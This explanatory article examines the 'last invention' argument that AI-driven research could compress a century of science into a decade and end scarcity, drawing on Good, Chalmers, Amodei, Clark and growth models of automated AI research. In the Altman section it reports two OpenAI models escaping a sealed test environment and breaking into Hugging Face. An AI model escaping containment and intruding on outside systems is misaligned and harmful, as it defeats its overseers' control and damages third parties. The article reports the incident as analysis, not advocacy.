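# The "last invention" argument: could AI speed up science enough to end scarcity?

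## The argument and its five steps

The "last invention" argument is the claim that machines better than people at research would take over the work of inventing, and could go on to make the necessities and comforts of life plentiful for everyone. The name comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

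The philosopher David Chalmers later spelt out the inference in *The Singularity* (2010). Because people built the first machine, he argued, it is one of the things that human designers can make. But it designs better than any human, so it can make something better than the best human design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. Chalmers points out that this assumes intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between systems. The argument also leaves open how much better each machine is than the last, and an explosion needs gains that don't shrink too quickly. If the first gain were ten points on some scale, and each later gain were half the one before, the machines would keep improving for ever, but their total gain would never exceed twenty points.

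Good was unsure whether the machine would be a blessing. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". The condition about control reflects the same caution. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage almost always leave the condition out. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, as does the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, though Good also omitted it when he repeated the line in the paper's conclusions. Roberts (2026), in *AI*, a post on the race between AI companies, quotes the whole sentence. Whether developers can keep such machines under control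 depends on separate evidence, but the condition applies to everything that follows from the machine's existence, including abundance.

The word "need" also matters. It means that people would no longer have to invent things but still could, much as they still play chess even though computers are better at it. An article from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extinction-level risks, changes Good's phrase to the last invention that mankind "will ever make", which implies that people would stop inventing.

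### From intelligence explosion to age of abundance

The 1965 passage is about machines that design machines and does not mention food, houses or medicine. Good had already connected intelligent machines to human welfare in earlier work. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) predicted that people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and would no longer have to work. The result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected an explosive development in science, far faster than any before it, with medicine making "giant strides every month". He expected overpopulation and unemployment to come with it.

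The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good, including the condition, but thought Good had stopped too early. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. His term for the turning point, "the Singularity", is still in use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tied the phrase most closely to material plenty. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make", because it would do research better than any person and possibly better than all people together. It would quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. With advanced nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules, it could eliminate disease and poverty. In a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter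 than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) dropped the "may" and said that machine intelligence "is" the last invention humanity will need to make, according to the wording that Singularity Weblog printed.

Company founders now use the argument to describe the next few years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. He said that the pace of science as a whole would rise, bringing "great wealth and potentially great peril" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). At a White House event that autumn, Elon Musk predicted an "age of abundance" for everyone (Hilotin 2026, *Elon Musk*). Both men have a stake in companies that sell AI, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to examine the reasoning step by step.

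### The five steps

Several separate inferences lie between a machine that designs machines and an age of abundance. Laid end to end, they are these:

1. AI can do the work of researchers.
2. The extra research effort makes discovery much faster.
3. The discoveries become usable products.
4. The products become cheap and reach everyone.
5. Plenty of this kind ends scarcity.

The move from the first step to the second depends largely on copying. Training a scientist takes decades, but an artificial mind is software. Bostrom notes that once one exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. If one system can do a researcher's job, a million copies can do the jobs of a million researchers, as long as there are enough chips and electricity.

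Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. Good saw that the first step might fail because machines might reach a limit and turn out "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and translating, though he thought this unlikely. Even if machines can do everything that a scientist does, discovery may not go much faster. An editor of the book in which the 1962 essay appeared warned in a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Some experiments also can't be sped up. For example, finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years means waiting ten years. Economists use the term "bottleneck" for a necessary task that stays slow and limits the whole process, however fast the other tasks become.

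Even if discovery speeds up, a discovery is not yet something people can use. Roberts recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It is a great result, but it did not lower any household's bills. A new battery material needs a factory, and a new medicine needs trials, a regulator's approval and doctors who will prescribe it. Vinge remarked in passing that rapid progress without superhuman minds would amount to "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". One can share this worry without his assumption about superhuman minds. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the prospect of self-improving AI but argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of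 work.

Even usable products may stay expensive or reach only some people. A cure, for example, can cost more than most patients can pay. Bostrom warned in the same paper that a superintelligence's makers might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who shares much of Musk's optimism, agreed that money might not matter by 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Most people also buy things with their wages, so if machines do the work, even very cheap goods are out of reach for anyone who loses a wage and gets no other income in its place.

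Long chains of reasoning tend to seem more likely to be right than they are. Someone who thought each of the five steps was 80% likely, given the ones before it, would have to put the whole chain at about 33% (0.8⁵). These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation a little understates the chance of abundance, which could also come about in other ways. For example, robots that did today's work with today's technology could make many goods much cheaper without any new discoveries.

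### Three claims and two kinds of scarcity

People who use the phrase "last invention" often treat three claims as one: that people will no longer need to invent, that a century of progress will fit into a decade, and that scarcity will end. The second claim is called the "compressed century". *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) sets out a well-known version of the hopeful case.

One of these claims could easily be true without the others. Machines could take over all the inventing but make progress no faster than people did, if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find. A compressed century could also happen with human scientists still running the laboratories and using AI as an instrument, so people would still need to invent. And a hundred years of progress, though large, is finite and might not end scarcity. The twentieth century multiplied incomes in the rich countries and brought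 antibiotics and jet travel, but it left a great many people poor.

Whether scarcity could end depends on what the word means. Economists mostly follow Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 defined their subject as the study of how people use limited means that have competing uses. Something is scarce in his sense if using it for one purpose means giving up another. Even a billionaire's time is scarce in this sense, and so is time on an AI chip, because a laboratory that uses an hour of it for cancer research cannot use the same hour for fusion. Invention cannot remove this kind of scarcity as long as people want more than one thing and have finite time, land and energy. Some goods, such as a house with the best view in town, are also desirable partly because others lack them.

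In everyday speech, scarcity means lacking necessities such as enough food or a decent place to live. Scarcity of this kind can end, and for some goods in some places it already has. Table salt was once valuable enough for governments to raise large revenues by taxing it. It still has a price, so it is still scarce in Robbins's sense, but hardly anyone in a rich country goes without salt because of the cost. Abundance, in the sense that matters for the argument, would mean the same was true of all the goods that meet ordinary needs. "AI will end scarcity" may therefore be false in the economist's sense but true in the everyday one, so refuting it in the first sense does not refute it in the second.

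### The arithmetic of growth

Claims about wealth usually come as growth rates, and small differences in a rate become enormous over time. If income grows at a rate g each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% a year, roughly the long-run pace of income per person in the United States, that gives 35 years. At 20% it gives 3.8 years. Take a country where the average income is $5,000 and ask when it will reach $40,000, which is three doublings away. The answer is 105 years at the slower rate and between eleven and twelve at the faster one. (An average can of course double while many people's incomes stand still.)

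The same arithmetic gives a growth rate for the compressed century. A hundred years of growth at 2% multiplies income by just over seven. To get there in ten years, income would have to grow by about 22% a year, as much as it grows in a decade at 2%. This assumes that the whole century of progress raises incomes without delay. If some of it stayed in the laboratory, or came as goods that national accounts measure badly, the recorded rate would be lower.

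Growth of 20% a year would be astonishing, but it would still be steady, with the same percentage every year. Economists reserve the term "explosive growth" for growth whose rate keeps rising. Chalmers quotes an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which AI systems design their own faster hardware. Computing speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, then after six months, then after three. Because the intervals keep halving, their total approaches four years, so in theory the speed would pass every limit before then. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would halt this growth well before the speed became infinite.

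Income can also grow without invention, because a country that builds more factories or puts more people to work will produce more with the technology it already has. To separate this from technological progress, economists calculate total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the usual textbook form, output equals A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, α is capital's share of income, and A is total factor productivity. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital's share is one third. The extra capital accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the growth, the extra labour accounts for about 0.7, and the remaining 1 point is growth in A.

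Nobody observes A directly. It is the part of output that the counted inputs don't explain, so better management raises it, and so do errors in the data. It is still economists' usual measure of technology, and one advantage is that an idea affects it only when people use that idea in production. A brilliant paper that no firm acts on doesn't change it. But A is a poor guide to some of what people would most want from faster science. A pill that cost a few pence to make and gave everyone ten more healthy years of retirement might barely raise it.

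## Why proponents expect a century of science in a decade

The best-known argument that AI could compress a century of science into a decade comes from Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he became chief executive of Anthropic. In October 2024 he tried to estimate how much faster research would go if AI could do it. He relies on his experience of what slows laboratories down rather than on a formal model, and calls the results "educated and useful guesses".

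He starts by defining "powerful AI" as a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write excellent novels or difficult software.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with text, sound, video, a keyboard and the internet, including ordering materials and directing experiments.
- It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
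- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His decade of rapid progress starts only when such a system exists. In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated the definition and still put powerful AI at least a year or two away.

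### What holds research up

Amodei does not expect such a system to transform the world within days, because experiments and hardware take time and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner. He therefore rejects the view that missing data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that better minds would add very little. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this worry.

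To find the truth in between, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. In the same way, the returns to intelligence are how much faster a task gets done when someone applies more or better thinking and everything else stays fixed. They are high when good ideas are what a project lacks, and low when it lacks something else. Amodei lists five things that can limit them:

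- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days.
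- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments are hard to change. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Only the physical laws are absolute limits. Given time, clever researchers can get around many of the others, for example by studying cell cultures instead of live animals or by building instruments to collect missing data. Amodei therefore expects the limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first and less over time. The compressed century depends on how far researchers get around them within ten years.

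### From one major discovery a year to ten

Amodei gives his most detailed answer for biology. Many biologists say that AI can analyse their data but can't produce more data or improve it. Amodei replies that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments, having robots or people carry them out, and inventing new ways of measuring things.

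His central claim is that a few discoveries drive most of biology's progress. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, and thinks that together they arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools, such as CRISPR, which edits genes; optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them; and genome sequencing, which reads DNA. These tools matter because they let researchers make progress despite biology's complexity and its shortage of good data.

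Amodei gives three reasons to think that such discoveries depend on talent. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than random search. Many could have come years earlier. For example, he writes that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And successful projects often began as cheap efforts or afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money. He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, giving "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years".

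Amodei needs a further assumption to get from ten times as many major discoveries to ten times as much progress. If these discoveries account for exactly half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, progress as a whole goes 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), and ten years bring 55 years' worth. For the full hundred years, the other half has to speed up tenfold too. Amodei assumes it would, because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries.

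He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten. Both would mean going at least a hundred times as fast, so his objection is to fitting the work into a single year. A project might need ten rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and followed by six months of thinking. It would take ten years, or five if the thinking took no time. With enough laboratories, virtual biologists could run a thousand such projects side by side and finish them all in five years, though none would be finished after one year. Better thinking could also reduce the number of rounds, if researchers learned more from each one.

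Amodei also lists what he thinks the decade might bring once trials are over (he expects these to go faster for drugs that work very well). The list includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, curing most mental illness, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. Some of this would be more than a century of progress at the old pace. By his figures, cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, but he suggests that a cut of 95% or more is possible. Even a 95% cut would take almost 150 years on the same trend.

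The claim about lifespan has even less support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, mostly because fewer people died young, whereas living to 150 would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges the difference but trusts the long-run trend to continue. He also notes that even if researchers succeeded within the decade, they might not know it by the end of it.

### How much depends on talent?

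CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because much of the 25-year delay between the first observation and gene editing in human cells came from a shortage of tools. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium, but nobody knew what they were for. Only in 2005 did biologists report that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. To see this they needed collections of sequenced genomes that hardly existed in the 1980s, so a genius in 1990 would have lacked the most important clue. In 2007 experimenters showed that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and by early 2013 several laboratories were using the system to edit genes in human cells. Some of the delay had other causes. Francisco Mojica, one of the biologists who spotted the match with viruses, had to try several journals before one would publish the finding.

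More talent might also have produced the tools earlier, since genome sequencing is itself on Amodei's list of major discoveries. But then the discoveries depend on one another more than he allows. If CRISPR required sequencing first, researchers could not have pursued both at once, and dependencies like this reduce how many discoveries can be made in a decade.

Repeat discoveries by the same people are better evidence, because luck alone would hardly ever produce them. If a hundred major discoveries fell at random among 100,000 biologists, the chance that anyone made two would be only about 5%. However, one major discovery also brings a scientist more money, better students and earlier access to new equipment. Any of these advantages could lead to the next discovery, and copying the scientist's mind a million times would not copy them.

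A list of successes also leaves out the failures. Perhaps many great discoveries came from cheap, unlikely projects because so many such projects are tried. If one in a thousand leads to a major discovery, ten discoveries a year require 10,000 attempts a year, and somebody has to run the experiments. AI could avoid most of that work if it could tell in advance which ideas would succeed. Finding out how much talent helps would require comparing the success rates of more and less able researchers with similar resources, counting failed projects, and Amodei doesn't make that comparison.

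He does offer AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a "proof of principle", though he notes that it is a narrow tool for a narrow problem. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. It is good evidence of what AI can do where the data already exist, but many of the problems on his list lack such an archive. His argument gives good reason to expect faster progress in biology, but much less reason to expect a tenfold speedup.

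### The objection that he is too cautious

Other critics think that a tenfold speed-up is far too low. They say Amodei writes as though AI would stay only a little cleverer than the best humans for the decade after it becomes powerful, when it would more likely keep improving. It could design better chips, expand the energy supply and build robots to run experiments day and night. It might also build molecular machines that make the experiments much quicker. People and machines would be putting more thought into each bottleneck than civilisation has ever put into anything, so it is hard to be confident that every bottleneck would remain.

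Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains once other things are in short supply. In the ten-round project, for example, if one machine can already plan each round instantly, a machine a thousand times cleverer won't finish any sooner.

This answer works only while each round still takes six months. If better cell models cut that to one month, the project would take ten months instead of five years. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around such limits, so he and these critics mostly disagree about how soon that would happen, which neither side has measured. In another footnote, he adds that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, which may be a good reason to go slowly but isn't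 evidence that machines couldn't go faster.

In a later essay, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on its next models, and that one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within a year or two. If so, AI is unlikely to stop at the level of the best humans, which strengthens one part of the critics' case. That would not settle whether a much more intelligent AI could get results from cell cultures any faster.

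### How Hassabis, Altman and Clark put the case

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, talks of "radical abundance". In interviews he has described "root node" problems, whose solutions open up whole branches of further research. This resembles Amodei's idea that a few discoveries drive the rest, but Hassabis puts more weight on energy. If AI helped make clean energy very cheap, for example through nuclear fusion, then other things that take a lot of energy, such as desalination, would become cheap too. He regards sharing the gains fairly as a political problem that science won't solve.

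Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case in a 2025 essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) highlights his view that scientific progress is the biggest driver of progress overall. Altman treats intelligence and energy as the two fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. He does not include slow experiments, which are central to Amodei's argument, among these limits. He also imagines AI doing a decade's worth of AI research in a year, or even a month. That would be impossible for research that has to wait for mice to age, but it is less far-fetched for software research, where many experiments take hours.

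Altman has since gone further, saying in a podcast on July 25, 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) quote and dispute this claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported an expert's view that the break-in did not prove Altman right. The break-in was evidence that the models were skilled at hacking, but not that science as a whole had sped up.

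People also mean different things by "singularity". Amodei uses the word for a near-instant transformation, which he rejects. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results, so Anthropic's two co-founders can both be right. Clark's definition is easier to meet, since a flood of correct proofs that nobody had time to read would count even if it made no one healthier or richer.

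In the lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting, Clark argued mainly from the number of researchers. He asked what would happen if the world's roughly ten million scientists directed a billion virtual ones, but he didn't say how much faster discovery would become. For a hundredfold increase in researchers to produce Amodei's tenfold speed-up, each doubling of their number would have to raise the rate of discovery by about 41%. That would be a large gain, though well short of the 100% expected if discovery rose in proportion to the number of researchers.

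Clark accepts that a billion virtual scientists would soon run out of laboratories, and that many new drug candidates would help little if doctors could test only a few. Amodei hopes AI will find ways around such shortages. Clark asks governments to start building laboratories, robots and testing capacity now.

The lecture also included a scenario in which American GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030, provided that AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly through the economy. It is the most extreme of three from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), an article with an excited tone from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The other two reach $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion, compared with $33.5 trillion if AI adds nothing and growth stays at about 2% a year. Even the most extreme scenario implies average growth of about 8% a year from 2025,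 which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is far below the 22% a year of a full compressed century.

As evidence that AI can do frontier science, Clark cited examples from mathematics, biology and robotics, along with a series of test scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems in TheoPhysEval. Its score rose during marking because, in several cases where it disagreed with the experts, they checked their work and found that their own answers were wrong. Clark also reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, had risen from 2% in November 2024 to 94%.

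These results support the first step of the last invention argument, that AI can do the work of researchers, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of discovery. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) points out that the 94% leaves out FrontierMath's separate top tier of 43 problems. It adds that the physicists behind TheoPhysEval caution that AI agents had not yet turned success on set problems into new advances in theoretical physics. Scientists often have to find a question worth asking, but in a test somebody has already chosen the question and knows that it has an answer.

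In a talk at Oxford in May 2026, Clark also predicted that people and AI working together would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). Even if he is right, one such discovery would be only a small part of a century's scientific progress.

### How far to trust the estimates

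All four men lead or helped to found companies that sell AI, and hopes of ending disease help such companies attract investors and friendly laws. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please, a newsletter that is also enthusiastic about faster growth, describes Altman as "hardly a disinterested observer". Amodei himself writes that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". The conflict of interest matters most for claims that readers can't check, such as a chief executive's sense that ten times faster is about right. It matters less for the history of CRISPR, which anyone can look up to see how well it fits the argument.

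People who have worked in laboratories know which steps are slow and why, so their judgement about what limits research is valuable. A sceptic could accept all five of Amodei's limits. Experience is a much poorer guide to the size of the speed-up, because no scientist has seen a field gain a million expert researchers at once. Amodei says that his list of predictions "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details", but his main claim is specific enough for others to test. He expects that once powerful AI exists, biology will start to produce about ten discoveries a year as important as CRISPR, instead of one.

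## Growth models in which automated research speeds up the economy

Amodei's tenfold speed-up and Clark's billion virtual scientists both leave open how much faster technology improves when research effort rises by a given amount. Economists describe that relationship with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the technology already reached. A common version is:

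growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, counted in researchers or their equivalent. A is the level of technology, measured as total factor productivity. The constant α only sets the scale and is unrelated to capital's share of income, which economists also call α. The two exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. Economists usually set it below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results, an effect known as "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, a hundredfold rise in research effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast.

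The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Economists call this "fishing out", because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, the same researchers can produce only about a fifth as much growth after each doubling of technology.

### A century in a decade, worked through

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use this equation to ask whether AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They assume that λ is 0.75, β is 2.4, and the number of researchers would grow by 4% a year without AI. Technology then grows steadily at λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year, the rate at which the extra researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find. Better technology also leads to more investment in machines, so if capital's share of income is one third, technology growth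 of 1.25% raises income per person by about 1.9% a year, which is fairly close to the 2% long-run growth of American incomes.

A compressed century requires technology to grow by 12.5% a year for ten years. Reaching that rate immediately requires research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort must then keep growing to sustain the rate, because when technology advances ten times as fast, ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. It has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years (1.4^10). In total, research effort must rise about 620-fold.

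A single jump in research effort would not be enough to sustain the faster pace. Suppose Clark's hundredfold increase happened overnight and effort then stayed level. The first decade would produce roughly 78 years of progress at the old pace, but the second would produce only about 21, because the easier ideas would already have been found.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to keep growing much faster than 40% a year. They start from the point when AI systems contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers do, which they consider likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs then stop growing, but each year better algorithms make AI 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run it doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology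 would reach around 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old pace.

Solving the equation in continuous time from the same starting values gives a somewhat lower figure of about 33 times, or 280 years. This is still far more than a century, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact method, though it does depend on λ.

Historical growth provides little evidence about λ by itself, because steady growth depends only on the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 0.25 and a β of 0.8 would also give 1.25% a year, but the same ten-million-fold rise in effort would then bring only about 86 years of progress in the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5, and even at 0.5 the decade would bring about 220 years of progress. They also cite a reason λ might be higher for AI. As the research profession grew, it may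 have taken in less able people, which would look like duplication in the data. Copies of the best AI model would not become less able as their number grew.

The scale of the extrapolation is a bigger worry. By one estimate, the world's effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020. Ten-million-fold growth from today's roughly ten million researchers would give the equivalent of 100 trillion. Nobody knows whether an exponent that fits a twentyfold rise would still hold for a ten-million-fold one, or whether there would be enough useful research for that many researchers to do.

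MacAskill and Moorhouse test their result in a footnote by assuming that progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Every tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate, so each additional researcher contributes less than the last. This could happen if researchers finished all the work that can be done in parallel and then had to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. A ten-million-fold rise in effort would lift growth from 1.5% a year to only about 19.6%, even if ideas never became harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do become harder to find.

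The result is weaker still because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold each year, growth rises in a straight line and averages about 10.6%, which gives around 70 years of progress. That would be extraordinary, but less than a compressed century.

### AI that improves AI

In these calculations, research effort grows at a rate chosen in advance. Good's intelligence explosion adds a feedback loop, in which research produces better AI and better AI does more research. To avoid the problem of measuring intelligence, most economists who model this loop measure software efficiency, which is how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power.

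Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of virtual researchers those chips can run. The larger workforce makes discoveries 2^λ times as fast, but the next improvements are also 2^β times as hard to find. If λ is greater than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last and growth is explosive. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer and progress slows, as in the example of shrinking gains that Chalmers has to rule out for his argument to work. The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio λ ÷ β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, is above 1.

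For the economy as a whole, this ratio is about one third. It seems to be much higher for AI software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

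Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, call the evidence preliminary. The estimates come from limited historical data, and past progress in software relied on a rapidly growing supply of chips, which researchers need to test their ideas. The available data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Software improvements might be enough if small experiments predict what will work at large scale.

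*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the loop to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. The paper measures AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Multiplying a model's training efficiency by about 2.7 raises its score by roughly 6.5 points. The paper puts the returns to research effort at about 1, so each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

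Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point, compounded. They base this on the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and on later reports from the company's engineers that AI made them four times as productive. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would put the loop further below the threshold, but they also find signs that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

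An accelerating loop need not lead to a mathematical singularity, where the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the standard equations make a singularity look easier to reach than it is, because they assume that improvement is continuous. In practice, each turn of the loop takes time, because developers have to train a new model before it can help design the next one. Chan and colleagues note that training can take three months or more.

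If each turn took at least three months, at most 40 would fit into a decade, and the total improvement would be finite however large each step was. In the example that Chalmers quotes, computing speed reaches infinity only because the intervals between doublings shrink towards zero. Growth could still be enormous under this limit, since 40 doublings would multiply efficiency about a trillion times.

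Ord thinks a different pattern is more likely. As AI takes over the research, each turn gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but steady rate, then eventually slows as the systems approach some limit. A singularity in a model is therefore a sign that the model will stop fitting reality before the date of the singularity, so that date is a poor guide to when anything will happen.

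### From better software to a larger economy

Software could improve explosively without making the rest of the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI do AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in other work. The feedback loop in software improvement requires only narrow abilities, but expanding the wider economy requires broad ones too. An AI system might become superb at making training code run faster, where a computer can check every attempt within minutes, yet remain mediocre at running a hospital or developing a drug.

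In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the loop to several industries. They model an innovation network, in which research and automation in one industry make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. There is also a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

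Industries that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose that in both software and chip design, a 1% advance in a field's own technology raises the amount it improves each year by 0.6%. Neither field can sustain its growth rate by itself, because its yearly improvements grow more slowly than its technology does. Now suppose that a 1% advance in each field also raises yearly improvements in the other by 0.5%. If both fields advance by 1%, the yearly improvements in each go up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. (These numbers are made up. With many unequal industries, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a single number for its overall strength, is greater than one.)

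In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The 5% is strikingly small, but full automation of software research is a large assumption, and no company has yet achieved it. Ord's point about the length of each turn also applies, so the six-year figure is more useful as a sign of how strong the loops are in the model than as a forecast of when a singularity would occur. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads quickly enough, although economists dispute how much a few essential tasks could limit overall growth.

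### Automating production or automating research

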